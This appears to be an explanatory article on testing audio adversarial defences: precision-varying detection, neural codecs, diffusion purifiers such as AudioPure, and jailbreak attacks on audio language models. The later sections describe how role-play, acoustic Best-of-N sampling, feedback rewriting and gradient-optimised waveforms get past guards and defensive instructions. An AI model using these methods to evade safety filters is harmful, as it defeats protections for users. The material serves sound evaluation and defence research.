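Computers can store a neural network's numbers in several formats. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while FP16 and BF16 use 16 and round more coarsely. In their 2026 work on Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP), Pizarro and colleagues found that an adversarial example computed in one format often fails in another, whereas ordinary speech gives nearly the same transcript in all three.

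In its simplest form, PVP picks a format at random for each recording. This barely affects most recognisers on clean speech, but it is a weak defence. On one English recogniser trained in FP32, Carlini-Wagner examples always produced the attacker's exact sentence in FP32, but failed to do so in 28% of cases in FP16 and 83% in BF16. With a random format, about 61% of attempts still succeeded.

As a detector, PVP transcribes the recording in all three formats and averages the word error rates between the three pairs of transcripts. If two transcripts agree and the third differs from each by 30%, the average is (0 + 30 + 30) / 3 = 20%. For ordinary speech, the average was well below 1% on most of the recognisers for which the paper gives a figure. On English, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98 for two types of recogniser, but only 0.75 to 0.86 for Whisper and another Transformer.

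The researchers also built two combined detectors. One uses the PVP score and DistriBlock's average entropy, and the other uses the average entropy in each of the three formats. The researchers tested adaptive attacks on 100 German recordings, using three versions of one recogniser, each trained in a different format. The table shows results for the version trained in FP32.

| Detector | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, adaptive attack | Segmental signal-to-noise ratio, adaptive attack |
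|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.92 | 0.48 | 18.00 dB |
| DistriBlock | 0.95 | 0.69 | 14.50 dB |
| PVP score with entropy | 0.99 | 0.63 | 8.79 dB |
| entropy in three formats | 0.95 | 0.47 | −0.54 dB |

Every adaptive example produced the exact target sentence. PVP alone offered almost no protection. The attack evaded it by averaging the transcription loss over the three formats, which needed only about 1 dB more noise than the ordinary attack, whose ratio was 18.96 dB. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a similar, earlier attack on images. It targeted EMPIR, a defence in which three networks of different precision vote on the answer. Averaging the networks' outputs and running PGD for 100 steps cut EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%, with less than a third of the perturbation budget at which the original evaluation had reported 13.5%.

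The combined detectors also failed to stop the attack, but they made it much noisier. The speech-to-perturbation ratio was −0.54 dB, which means the perturbation was about as strong as the speech. On the other two versions of the recogniser, the ratios were 3.57 and 1.40 dB, so the attack was still far noisier than the ordinary one.

Quieter adversarial examples may well exist, because the adaptive attack ran for only 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the ordinary one, although it had more conditions to satisfy. Earlier results for DistriBlock also show how much the noise level can depend on the attack. In 2023, evading DistriBlock on a German recogniser of the same type required noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of −12 dB. In 2026, the ratio was about 15 dB with the same number of steps. The two attacks are not equivalent, because they targeted different measures of uncertainty and the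 later one left the detector with an AUC of about 0.69. But a difference of about 27 dB is too large to treat either figure as the least noise an attacker needs. Running the attack on the combined detectors for 4,000 steps or more, with several weights, would better test how much noise they force an attacker to add.

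## How can a tester tell a strong defence from a weak attack?

An attack may fail because no harmful perturbation exists within the budget, or only because gradient masking kept the attacker from finding one. Rounding, random noise and long chains of calculations can all cause masking. A long chain can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or force the attacker to approximate it. Masking is often a side effect of how a defence works, so the defence's designers may not notice it.

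In a 2026 study of neural codecs, a standard adaptive attack failed in this way. Nobody has yet settled how much of the robustness reported for AudioPure, a well-known audio purifier, is real.

### How a neural codec blocks the gradient

A neural codec has an encoder, which turns each short slice of sound into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the list back into sound. Between them, the codec replaces the list with the nearest entry in a fixed table called a codebook, so that it only has to store the entry's position. One codebook is too coarse for good speech. Many codecs therefore use residual vector quantisation, in which a second codebook approximates what the first one missed, a third approximates what is still missing, and so on. If r₁ is the encoder's output, stage k computes

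qₖ = the entry of codebook k nearest to rₖ, and rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ,

and the decoder receives the sum of all the qₖ.

Suppose the encoder outputs the single number 0.83. The first codebook contains 0, 0.5 and 1, so the codec picks the nearest value, 1, which leaves a remainder of −0.17. The second codebook contains −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the codec picks −0.2, and the decoder receives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If a perturbation moves 0.83 to 0.84, both choices stay the same and the decoder still receives 0.8. Just above 0.85, the second choice changes to −0.1 and the decoder receives 0.9. The decoder's input is constant between these jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

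Prescott and colleagues placed three such codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, in front of the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. They varied the number of codebooks, which they call the depth, from 2 to 32. A shallow codec discards more of the perturbation but also more of the speech.

### Three attacks on the same codecs

All three attacks were untargeted and took 100 steps of size ε/40, so a sample needed 80 steps to move from one limit to the other. They differed only in the gradient they followed. Here C is the codec, f the recogniser and L its loss.

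- Ordinary PGD ignores the codec and uses ∇L(f(x + δ), y).
- BPDA with EOT runs the real codec but treats its gradient as that of the identity function. It uses (1/8) · Σ ∇L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = C(x + δ + ηⱼ) for eight draws of faint random noise ηⱼ.
- SoftVQ-PGD uses ∇L(f(C̃(x + δ)), y), where C̃ is a softened copy of the codec that has a proper gradient.

The codecs are not random. The attacker adds the noise ηⱼ to smooth out the jumps.

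To soften the codec, the third attack replaces each choice of a single entry with a weighted average of all entries in the codebook. Entry eⱼ gets the weight

wⱼ = exp(−‖r − eⱼ‖² / τ) / Σₗ exp(−‖r − eₗ‖² / τ),

where the temperature τ controls how strongly the nearest entry dominates. Take a codebook with the entries 0 and 1, and r = 0.4. The real codec picks 0. With τ = 0.1, the average is 0.12, and raising r to 0.45 increases it to 0.27, although the real codec would still pick 0. The gradient of the softened codec therefore points towards the jump at 0.5 before r gets there.

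A higher τ gives a smoother path but a less faithful copy. At τ = 1, the average for r = 0.4 is 0.45. The attack starts with τ near 1 and lowers it to 0.1 as it runs. Prescott and colleagues always measured the result on the real codec.

The table gives Whisper's word error rates in per cent. The compression formats and codecs ran at about 4.5 kilobits per second, except MP3, which needed 8.

| Defence | Ordinary PGD, ε = 0.001 | BPDA with EOT, ε = 0.005 | BPDA with EOT, ε = 0.01 | BPDA with EOT, ε = 0.02 |
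|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 38.46 | – | – | – |
| MP3 | 19.59 | 59.15 | 104.69 | 107.46 |
| Opus | 19.22 | 21.87 | 32.57 | 55.08 |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.53 | 7.10 | 11.15 | 24.66 |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.07 | 7.03 | 8.70 | 16.09 |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.94 | 7.04 | 10.77 | 23.15 |

BPDA with EOT made the codecs look stronger than they are. At ε = 0.005, Whisper's error rate under this attack was about 7% behind each codec, compared with 59% behind MP3. Ordinary PGD caused more errors behind the codecs at ε = 0.001, even though it ignored them. Every perturbation allowed at 0.001 is also allowed at 0.005, so an attack that takes the codec into account should do at least as well with the larger budget. The differences are larger than the sampling error, so BPDA with EOT must have missed perturbations that PGD found.

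### The loss that hardly moved

Prescott and colleagues traced the weakness by checking how much each attack had raised its own loss. BPDA with EOT raised its loss only modestly, even with the larger budgets, whereas SoftVQ-PGD raised its loss much more on both recognisers. If the loss barely rises, the low error rate reflects a search that made almost no progress.

The losses are not exactly comparable, because SoftVQ-PGD computes its loss on the softened codec, and a high loss there may not mean errors on the real one. The word error rates on the real codecs are better evidence. At ε = 0.005, SoftVQ-PGD generally caused the most errors of the three attacks, and its word error rates were substantially higher than the others' at shallow and middle depths. The paper plots these rates but doesn't list the numbers.

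The stronger attack also changed which depth looked best. Under ordinary PGD, the error rate was often lowest at middle depths, because a shallow codec garbled the speech and a deep one preserved the perturbation. Under SoftVQ-PGD, the error rate mostly levelled off or fell as the codec got deeper, although DAC with Whisper was an exception. A developer who chose the depth using ordinary PGD would be tuning the defence against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

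The identity function probably fails here because a neural codec rebuilds the waveform instead of adjusting each sample. Raising one input sample usually raises the same output sample with rounding, but it may not with a codec. More computation would probably not have made the attack succeed. In a trial on 50 recordings, Prescott and colleagues saw the same trends when they varied the number of steps, the number of draws and the noise level.

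SoftVQ-PGD may also be too weak. The effect of a given τ depends on how far apart a codebook's entries are, but the researchers used one τ schedule for every codec and depth. They also ran no restarts, and they say their results are not worst-case estimates. The study covers only untargeted attacks with a limit on the change to each sample, tested on audiobook recordings and two fairly small recognisers. It shows that the codecs are weaker than they appeared under BPDA with EOT, but their true robustness could be even lower.

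### AudioPure and its approximate gradients

AudioPure, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, cleans a recording with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in small steps. It first adds noise of its own:

noisy recording = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · z,

where z is Gaussian noise and ᾱ falls as the number of diffusion steps grows. The network then removes the noise in the same number of steps, and ideally removes the perturbation with it. The default is three steps. With the model's usual settings, √(1 − ᾱ) is then about 0.024, so the added noise is about 12 times as large as the biggest change allowed to the attacker, 0.002.

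Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure on a classifier of spoken digits. The table gives the percentage of recordings classified correctly. The simple transformations are two kinds of smoothing, downsampling, and two frequency filters.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 3 | 1 | 21 |
| five simple transformations | 99–100 | 2–6 | 1 | 16–24 |
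| adversarial training | 100 | 86 | 71 | 92 |
| AudioPure | 97 | 89 | 84 | 86 |

AudioPure kept 84% accuracy under an attack that cut accuracy to 1% with the simple transformations. But on a second set of keywords, ten-step PGD cut AudioPure's accuracy from 91% to 61%.

The PGD attack took AudioPure into account, but with gradients from the adjoint method. Ordinary backpropagation stores every intermediate result of the purification and then works backwards through them, so the memory it needs grows with the number of steps. The adjoint method stores only the final output and reconstructs the earlier states by running the process in reverse. If dx/dt = h(x, t) describes how the recording changes, leaving the noise aside, the gradient a = ∂L/∂x follows a second equation,

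da/dt = −a · ∂h/∂x,

which the method solves at the same time.

This is exact in theory, but a computer solves both equations in steps of finite size. Suppose one step subtracts half the current value, which turns 1 into 0.5. Running the step in reverse adds half the current value, which turns 0.5 into 0.75 instead of 1. The method then computes the network's gradient at 0.75, where it may differ from the gradient at 1. Wu and colleagues wrote that their attacker could accurately compute the full gradients, so they evidently didn't expect this error to matter.

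### The same gradients on images

AudioPure took its method from DiffPure, a purifier for images. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, evaluated it with adjoint gradients because they use constant memory. Later research on images has repeatedly shown that such gradients can make a purifier look much stronger than it is.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked DiffPure on small photographs with 200 steps of PGD and 20 random draws per step. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA and 74.38% with adjoint gradients. It fell to 46.84% when they computed gradients through a copy of the purifier with few enough denoising steps for ordinary backpropagation, although these gradients only approximated those of the full purifier.

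Another of their tests compared adjoint and exact gradients on SODEF, a defence that does not use diffusion. Robust accuracy was 57.76% with adjoint gradients and 49.28% with exact ones. The same classifier scored 53.69% without the defence, so the defence lowered robust accuracy, but adjoint gradients made it appear to help.

Later researchers got exact gradients through the full purifier by using checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others, so it uses less memory but takes longer. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used this method and found that DiffPure and a similar purifier, GDMP, performed worse than originally claimed. *ADBM* (2024) calls the adjoint evaluation flawed and considers the re-tests insufficient, partly because the re-tests used too few steps or random draws. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024),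 in *DiffBreak*, blamed the apparent robustness of diffusion purifiers on inaccurate gradients and on tests that purified each image only once. They found that the defence collapses against an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly.

AudioPure's 84% could be overstated for the same reason, but the error may be smaller because inaccuracies build up less over its three denoising steps than over DiffPure's dozens. Exact gradients should also be practical to compute, since they require storing only three passes through a fairly small network, but nobody appears to have published a test of AudioPure on its original task with exact gradients.

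Until someone attacks AudioPure with better gradients, its comparison with adversarial training is unreliable. Ordinary gradients pass through an adversarially trained classifier without approximation, so its 71% accuracy comes from a sounder test. AudioPure scores 13 points higher, but Lee and Kim's better gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 27.5 points, and a drop half that size would erase AudioPure's lead.

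### What the follow-ups tested

*Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues, 2024) uses AudioPure's diffusion model to purify audio before it reaches DeepSpeech. Without the purifier, Carlini-Wagner examples produced the attacker's chosen sentence in 71% to 94% of cases, depending on sentence length. With two diffusion steps, they never did, and the paper concludes that two steps defend completely. But the researchers had computed the examples on DeepSpeech alone, so the result applies only to attackers who don't know about the purifier. The two-step transcripts were also poor, with a character error rate of about 33% to 35% on clean speech and 54% to 60% on attacked speech.

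Bai and colleagues (2026) came closest to a re-test. They used AudioPure with a single diffusion step to protect a speaker-verification system, and they also split AudioPure into its parts. The table gives equal error rates under 50 steps of MI-FGSM, with the attack computed first on the verification system alone and then through the defence.

| Defence | Attack ignores defence | Attack adapted |
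|---|---|---|
| none | 69.35% | – |
| AudioPure, one step | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| added noise only | 3.80% | 41.60% |

When the attack ignored the defence, plain noise worked as well as the full AudioPure defence, and Bai and colleagues concluded that the noise provides most of the robustness. But the adapted attack defeated plain noise far more often than it defeated AudioPure, even though one diffusion step adds the same level of noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

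Either the denoising network provides real protection that the first test didn't reveal, or it interferes with the attacker's gradients. The paper says that the attacker computes gradients through the whole system, but doesn't name the method. A tester could help settle the question with little effort by running the examples that defeated the plain noise through AudioPure. If the error rate rose well above 10.40%, the adapted attack on AudioPure was too weak.

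Testers still use approximate gradients on diffusion purifiers. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) proposed a purifier for detectors of synthetic voices. They tested it using BPDA with EOT because backpropagation through the purifier takes so much computation. With 20 steps and eight draws per step, this attack raised the equal error rate on one detector to 25%, compared with about 4% for PGD that ignored the purifier. They acknowledge that more steps or draws might raise the error rate further. On images, the same approximation was the weakest of the three that Lee and Kim tried on DiffPure, so the 25% may be well below what a better attack would reach.

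### Checks for an attack that failed

Each of the following checks can expose a weak attack, but none can prove that an attack is strong. Several come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

Testers should first run the attack on the undefended system, with the settings they plan to use on the defended one. If it does little damage there, its failure against the defence is little evidence that the defence is strong. On a second detector, Kayhan and Yan's adaptive attack raised the equal error rate to only 23.33% without a defence, compared with 64.17% on the first. The 13.33% equal error rate with the purifier on this second detector is therefore weak evidence that the purifier works.

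The codec study shows why testers should record the loss at every step, ideally on the real defended system, even if the gradients come from a substitute. If the substitute's loss rises and the real one doesn't, the substitute is a poor copy. If neither rises, the gradient is probably useless, and the tester needs a different substitute before using more computation. If the real loss rises but the transcripts stay correct, the loss is a poor measure of transcription errors and the attack needs another objective.

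A tester can add steps until the attack stops improving. AudioPure's accuracy fell from 89% with ten steps of PGD to 84% with 70, then stayed level up to 150. Wu and colleagues concluded that the attack was almost optimal. However, a search that follows an inaccurate gradient also levels off eventually, so a plateau shows only that the tester ran enough steps.

Raising the budget tests whether the attack can succeed at all. With no limit, an attacker could replace the whole recording, so accuracy must eventually collapse. If it doesn't, the attack is flawed. Wu and colleagues tried budgets up to eight times the usual one, but with only ten steps of PGD. The table gives the percentage of digits classified correctly.

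| Largest change to any sample | AudioPure, 1 diffusion step | 3 diffusion steps | 10 diffusion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 94 | 89 | 67 |
| 0.004 | 76 | 86 | 66 |
| 0.008 | 27 | 85 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 53 | 63 |

Accuracy collapsed as expected with one diffusion step, but with ten, increasing the budget eightfold lowered it by only four points. The heavier noise may explain part of this, but the attack is probably not using the larger budget well. A test with 100 steps, exact gradients and still larger budgets would show whether accuracy eventually falls substantially. A larger budget should also never cause fewer errors, though it seemed to with the codecs. When this happens, the tester can start the larger-budget search from the perturbation found with the smaller budget.

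Random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation is a useful control because it separates the damage done by the search from the damage any disturbance would do. Prescott and colleagues sent such noise through the codecs and found error rates close to those for clean recordings at every depth. If an attack causes no more errors than this noise, its search has added nothing. Whisper's error rate was 5.25% on clean recordings without a codec and 7% under BPDA with EOT, so the attack can have had little effect. If random noise causes many errors, the defended system is fragile even without an attacker.

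If a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one, the white-box attack has failed, because it had access to more information. In a similar comparison in the codec study, ordinary PGD did more damage than BPDA with EOT, even though PGD used no information about the codec.

The results for AudioPure are less clear. PGD lowered accuracy about 20 points further than FAKEBOB did on both the undefended and the adversarially trained classifiers, but only two points further on AudioPure. Faulty gradients could explain the narrow gap, but so could a strong defence, because both attacks would fail against it. The gap is therefore a reason to check the gradients, not proof that they were wrong. Wu and colleagues also tried a transfer attack, which left accuracy at 94% or higher. Its substitute was a classifier without a purifier, so the attack did not optimise the perturbations to survive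 purification.

Software can also discard a successful attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last perturbation, even when only an earlier one had worked. One of these libraries was torchattacks, which Bai and colleagues used for their white-box attacks, though its developers may have changed the code since. Saving the best perturbation from the whole search avoids the problem.

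With a random defence, the tester should also submit each recording several times. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that a single try underestimates the risk from an attacker who can try again. For example, if AudioPure were 84% accurate on single tries, every recording might have a 16% chance of fooling it, and at least one of ten tries would then succeed 83% of the time. It's also possible that 16% of recordings would always fool it and the others never would, in which case ten tries would achieve no more than one. Wang and colleagues also warn that averaging gradients over all the defence's random draws can weaken an attack, since different draws may call for different perturbations. Wu and colleagues found that averaging over more draws barely changed AudioPure's accuracy, but an attack that concentrates on the most easily fooled draws could still be stronger.

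## Which attack should test a defence of an audio language model?

A speech recogniser fails when it outputs the wrong transcript, but an audio language model can recognise every word correctly and still fail by answering a request it should refuse. There is no single correct response to compare with, so testers usually have a second language model judge whether the response is unsafe. Limits on the perturbation also matter less, because the attacker is often the user and doesn't need to hide the sound from anyone.

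An attack can change the words, the manner of speaking or the waveform. A speaker can order the model to comply, present the request as part of a role-play, or surround it with harmless tasks. The speaker can also keep the request the same and change the language, accent, emotion or speed. Attacks on the waveform either apply ordinary processing, such as echo or compression, or add a perturbation computed from the model's gradients, as PGD does.

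A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need the benign refusal rate.

### The same guard against five attacks

Feng and colleagues tested two defences on ten open models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests read out by a speech synthesiser. One defence, VoiceShield, is a classifier based on Whisper that checks each recording and returns a fixed refusal if it seems harmful. The other is an instruction to the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally.

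The three attacks on the words made one attempt per request. The other two made 20, each with a different version of the recording, and counted as successful if any version drew an unsafe answer. The table gives averages over the ten models, in per cent.

| Attack | Attempts per request | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (plain harmful request) | 1 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
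| literal (orders the model to comply) | 1 | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| role-play | 1 | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| dilution with harmless tasks | 1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| waveform processing | 20 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| acoustic sampling (language and voice) | 20 | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| *benign refusal rate* | 1 | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

With VoiceShield in place, the literal attack succeeded 0.4% of the time and acoustic sampling succeeded 44.1% of the time. A tester who ran only one of them would think VoiceShield either nearly perfect or nearly useless, depending on the attack.

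The literal attack succeeded less often against the guard than a plain request, which succeeded 4.4% of the time. The forceful wording that works on an undefended model probably also makes the recording easier for the guard to recognise. An attack chosen for its results on undefended models can therefore be weaker against a defence than a plain request.

Part of the difference arises because acoustic sampling had 20 attempts and the literal attack only one. But waveform processing also had 20 attempts and reached only 18.9%, so the number of attempts can't explain all of it. The guard also almost eliminated the literal attack's success but barely changed acoustic sampling's.

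It is less clear which part of acoustic sampling got past the guard. For each request, the researchers used the plain English reading and 19 random combinations of language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed. About 86% of the recordings were in one of nine languages other than English, so the guard may have missed requests because they were translated rather than because the voices were unusual. Repeating the test in English alone would show which was the cause.

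*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight attacks on twelve models and found that language mattered more than voice when there was no guard. Changing the accent, the speaker's gender or the speech synthesiser hardly affected the average success rate of a single attempt, which stayed between about 22% and 25%. But variations with similar averages can succeed on different requests, so repeated sampling across them can succeed on more requests than any one variation does.

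Both defences made the models refuse more harmless requests, but the models also differed widely without any defence. Voxtral Small refused 1% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers in an average of 54% of tests, including those with plain requests. The smaller of two MOSS-Audio models refused 56% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers in 5% of tests.

The strongest attack varied by model too. On Audio Flamingo 3, waveform processing succeeded on 62% of requests and role-play on 5%. On Qwen3-Omni, role-play succeeded on 45% and waveform processing on 1%. A tester who chooses an attack by its average success rate may therefore choose one that works poorly on the model being tested.

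Acoustic sampling took about 75 seconds per request on the researchers' hardware, including speech synthesis and judging, compared with 11 seconds for the literal attack and 12 for role-play. Sending 100 requests to one model would therefore take about two hours with acoustic sampling and 18 to 20 minutes with either of the other attacks. The guard took 0.14 seconds per recording. The defensive instruction seemed to shorten answers to accepted requests from 6.3 to 4.5 seconds, but these averages cover only the requests that all ten models answered, of which there were 23 without the instruction and two with it.

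### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 30 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. One tester could therefore report 2% and another 45% for the same attack on the same defence, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

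Real attempts are rarely independent in this way, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Suppose half the requests succeed on 4% of attempts and the other half never do. The average success rate for one attempt is still 2%, but 30 attempts succeed on only 35% of requests. Testers should therefore measure success at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

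Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, introduced the attack that Feng and colleagues adapted. They varied the speed, pitch, volume and background sound of 159 spoken requests, with up to 7,200 versions of each. The attack succeeded on 59% to 87% of requests, depending on the model. The models, among them Gemini 1.5 Pro and an early voice version of GPT-4o, are now old, but the way success grew with the number of attempts is still useful. It roughly followed

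−log(success rate) = a · N⁻ᵇ,

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Suppose that 100 attempts succeed on 20% of requests and b is 0.3. The formula then predicts 45% for 1,000 attempts and 67% for 10,000. If the attempts were independent and all requests equally hard, 1,000 attempts would already reach 89%. For audio, forecasts from the first 1,000 attempts missed the result at 7,200 by an average of 2.5 percentage points.

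Varying the recording matters as well as the number of tries. With 500 attempts per request, sending varied recordings to GPT-4o succeeded on about three times as many requests as resending the same recording, and on almost five times as many for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When Hughes and colleagues resent inputs that had succeeded, the inputs worked again only about 20% of the time. A tester should therefore say whether they count one unsafe answer as a success or require a recording that works reliably.

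Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on 2% of requests after 20 attempts and on 45% after 600, assuming the mistakes are independent. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every flagged answer by hand. Feng and colleagues compared a sample of their judge's verdicts with human ones and found good agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). This is reassuring for single attempts, but it cannot rule out an error rate of one in 1,000.

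Peng and colleagues tested 246 harmful requests with attacks that used very different numbers of attempts. The table shows some of their results, in per cent. LLaMA-Guard is a filter that blocks the model's answer if it seems unsafe, and AdaShield is a defensive instruction. The table uses the paper's detailed results because several column headings in its summary of the defences are in the wrong order.

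| Attack | Attempts per request | No defence | LLaMA-Guard | AdaShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (plain harmful request) | 1 | 21.5 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| set of audio edits | 18 | 54.2 | 37.8 | 30.2 |
| persuasive rewriting | 40 | 90.4 | 82.1 | 57.2 |
| Best-of-N | 600 | 88.9 | 72.9 | 60.2 |
| rewriting with feedback | up to 30 | 96.2 | 81.0 | 75.9 |

LLaMA-Guard blocked nearly all unsafe answers to plain requests but failed against most repeated attacks, much as VoiceShield did. Disagreement between the filter and the judge may explain part of this failure. An attack with 600 attempts succeeds if the filter passes just one answer that the judge labels unsafe, and that answer may be borderline.

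A defence can also be useful by making attacks slower. AdaShield raised the average number of Best-of-N attempts before a success from 58 to 106. That average leaves out requests on which the attack never succeeded, so it understates the extra work. Such a defence would help a service that blocks users after 20 suspicious requests much more than one that lets them try indefinitely.

### What optimised waveform attacks need

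*AdvWave* (2024) describes an attack that uses the model's gradients. Some models convert sound into discrete units before the language model processes it, which blocks the gradient much as a codec's codebooks do. The attack therefore first searches for units that make the answer the attacker wants likely, then for a waveform that the model converts into those units.

The name AdvWave also covers a second attack that works without gradients. Another language model rewrites the request after each refusal, and a speech synthesiser reads out the new version. This is the "rewriting with feedback" that reached 96.2% in the comparison by Peng and colleagues. They ran the gradient version on only three models, where it averaged 81.2% and rewriting averaged 93.3%. A paper that reports a result for "AdvWave" should therefore name the version.

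The rewriting attack had an advantage in this comparison. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o with the same scoring instructions both to guide the rewriting and to judge the final answers, so the attack could continue until it got an answer that GPT-4o would rate unsafe. Using a different judge for the final score would have made the result more reliable.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined AdvWave-P, a variant that adds a perturbation to the whole recording, in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* They changed each sample by at most 0.01 and ran 3,000 steps for each of 520 requests. On Qwen2-Audio, the success rate rose from 0.8% for clean recordings to 76.7%. On LLaMA-Omni, it rose only from 41% to 61%, so most of the apparent success there did not require an attack.

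The 76.7% depends on the judge. One of the researchers labelled a mixed set of answers without knowing which came from attacked recordings. Among 120 answers to fully attacked recordings, the judge had missed 13 of 99 unsafe ones (13.1%) and wrongly flagged two of 21 safe ones (9.5%). Correcting for both errors gives

(0.767 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095 − 0.131) ≈ 0.87.

The judge therefore probably understated the attack's success rate, which plausibly lies between 83% and 95%. But on a subset of 50 requests, a stricter judge lowered the rate from 76% to 64%. When the model chose its words partly at random, instead of always choosing the most likely one, the success rate on the full set was between 56% and 75%.

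An attack that succeeds during optimisation may also fail when the recording is tested later. At limits of 0.005 and 0.02, the attack succeeded on 84% and 76% of 50 requests while it ran, but only 32% and 40% of the recordings worked when the researchers tested them in a fresh run of the model. They did not find the cause. A tester should count successes only after reloading the saved recordings and sending them through the complete defended system.

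Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed another gradient-based attack in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*. It took an average of 154 seconds to optimise on one graphics card. For attacks tailored to a single request, they set no effective limit on the perturbation, so the attack's success rates are not comparable with those of AdvWave-P. They sent each recording to the model ten times. On Qwen2-Audio, 83.6% of tries succeeded, and 90% of the recordings worked at least once.

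The attack transferred poorly to some models. Recordings computed on other models succeeded on at most 4% of requests to Qwen2-Audio, even though the attack usually worked when computed on Qwen2-Audio. None of the harmful requests worked on GPT-4o-Audio. Transfer success on the open model SALMONN was as high as 100% in ten tries, but all the ten-try results for that model are multiples of a third, so they probably come from only three requests.

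The paper also reports success rates of 13% to 34% on GPT-4o-Audio for an attack with a different goal. After someone else makes a harmless request, the attacker plays a sound to make the model reply with a fixed rude phrase. A successful attack disrupts the service but does not show that the model would give dangerous information.

| Attack | Access needed | Effort per request | Success with that access | Transfer to other models |
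|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvWave with gradients | parameters | not reported | 72–88% on three models | not reported |
| AdvWave-P | parameters | 3,000 steps | 76.7% on Qwen2-Audio | none between Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni |
| AudioJailbreak | parameters | 154 seconds on average | 90% on Qwen2-Audio in ten tries | 0–4% to Qwen2-Audio, 0% to GPT-4o-Audio |
| rewriting with feedback | answers | up to 30 rounds | 96.2% on twelve models | not needed |
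| Best-of-N | answers | up to 600 attempts | 88.9% on twelve models | not needed |

The success rates come from different requests, judges and noise limits, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. But rewriting and sampling test a closed service better than waveform attacks computed on another model, because they need no access to the model's parameters and can run directly against the service.

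### Matching the attack to the defence

Defences of audio language models often work against one kind of attack and fail against another. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) divides defences into changes inside the model and guardrails outside it. *AEGIS* works inside the model. It estimates how risky a request is from the model's internal activity and strengthens the tendency to refuse when the risk is above a threshold. The paper compares AEGIS with other defences on Qwen2-Audio, using three collections of recorded attacks. The third, SACRED-Bench, contains dialogues between several speakers. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

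| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench (part) | SACRED-Bench | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | – |
| ALMGuard | 13.1 | 22.7 | 43.6 | +12.0 points |
| Whisper transcribes the request first | 12.2 | 31.1 | 3.2 | +1.4 points |
| SARSteer | 4.4 | 6.1 | 26.9 | +41.6 points |
| AEGIS, trained without the collection tested | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 points |

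Transcribing the speech first almost eliminated unsafe answers to the dialogues but nearly doubled them on the JALMBench recordings. ALMGuard, which adds a protective sound to chosen frequencies, did not help on any of the three collections. Its designers also introduced AdvWave-P, so a fair test of ALMGuard's original purpose would include optimised perturbations.

Across six models, AEGIS reduced unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4% when its training included examples from the same collections, and to 2.6% when it did not. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 6.3 points in the first case. An adaptive waveform attack, which the paper did not test, should be optimised to produce the unsafe answer while keeping the risk score low. A tester could also keep rewriting and acoustically sampling the request until a version scores below the threshold.

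Among the attacks tested so far, repeated acoustic sampling is the best first choice for testing a guard that screens incoming speech. The samples should include several languages if the service accepts them. Dilution is a useful second test because it needs only one attempt, and VoiceShield lowered its success rate by little more than one percentage point. If the threat model includes access to the guard's parameters, the tester should also optimise a recording to both pass the guard and draw an unsafe answer from the model.

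Wording attacks test a defensive instruction more efficiently. In Feng and colleagues' tests, role-play succeeded 9.7% of the time with one attempt, almost the same rate as acoustic sampling with 20 attempts, and took less than a sixth of the time. A stronger test would give the rewriting model the instruction and have it adjust the request after each refusal. The same method suits a filter on the model's answers, provided each attempt passes through the filter and a different judge decides the final result.

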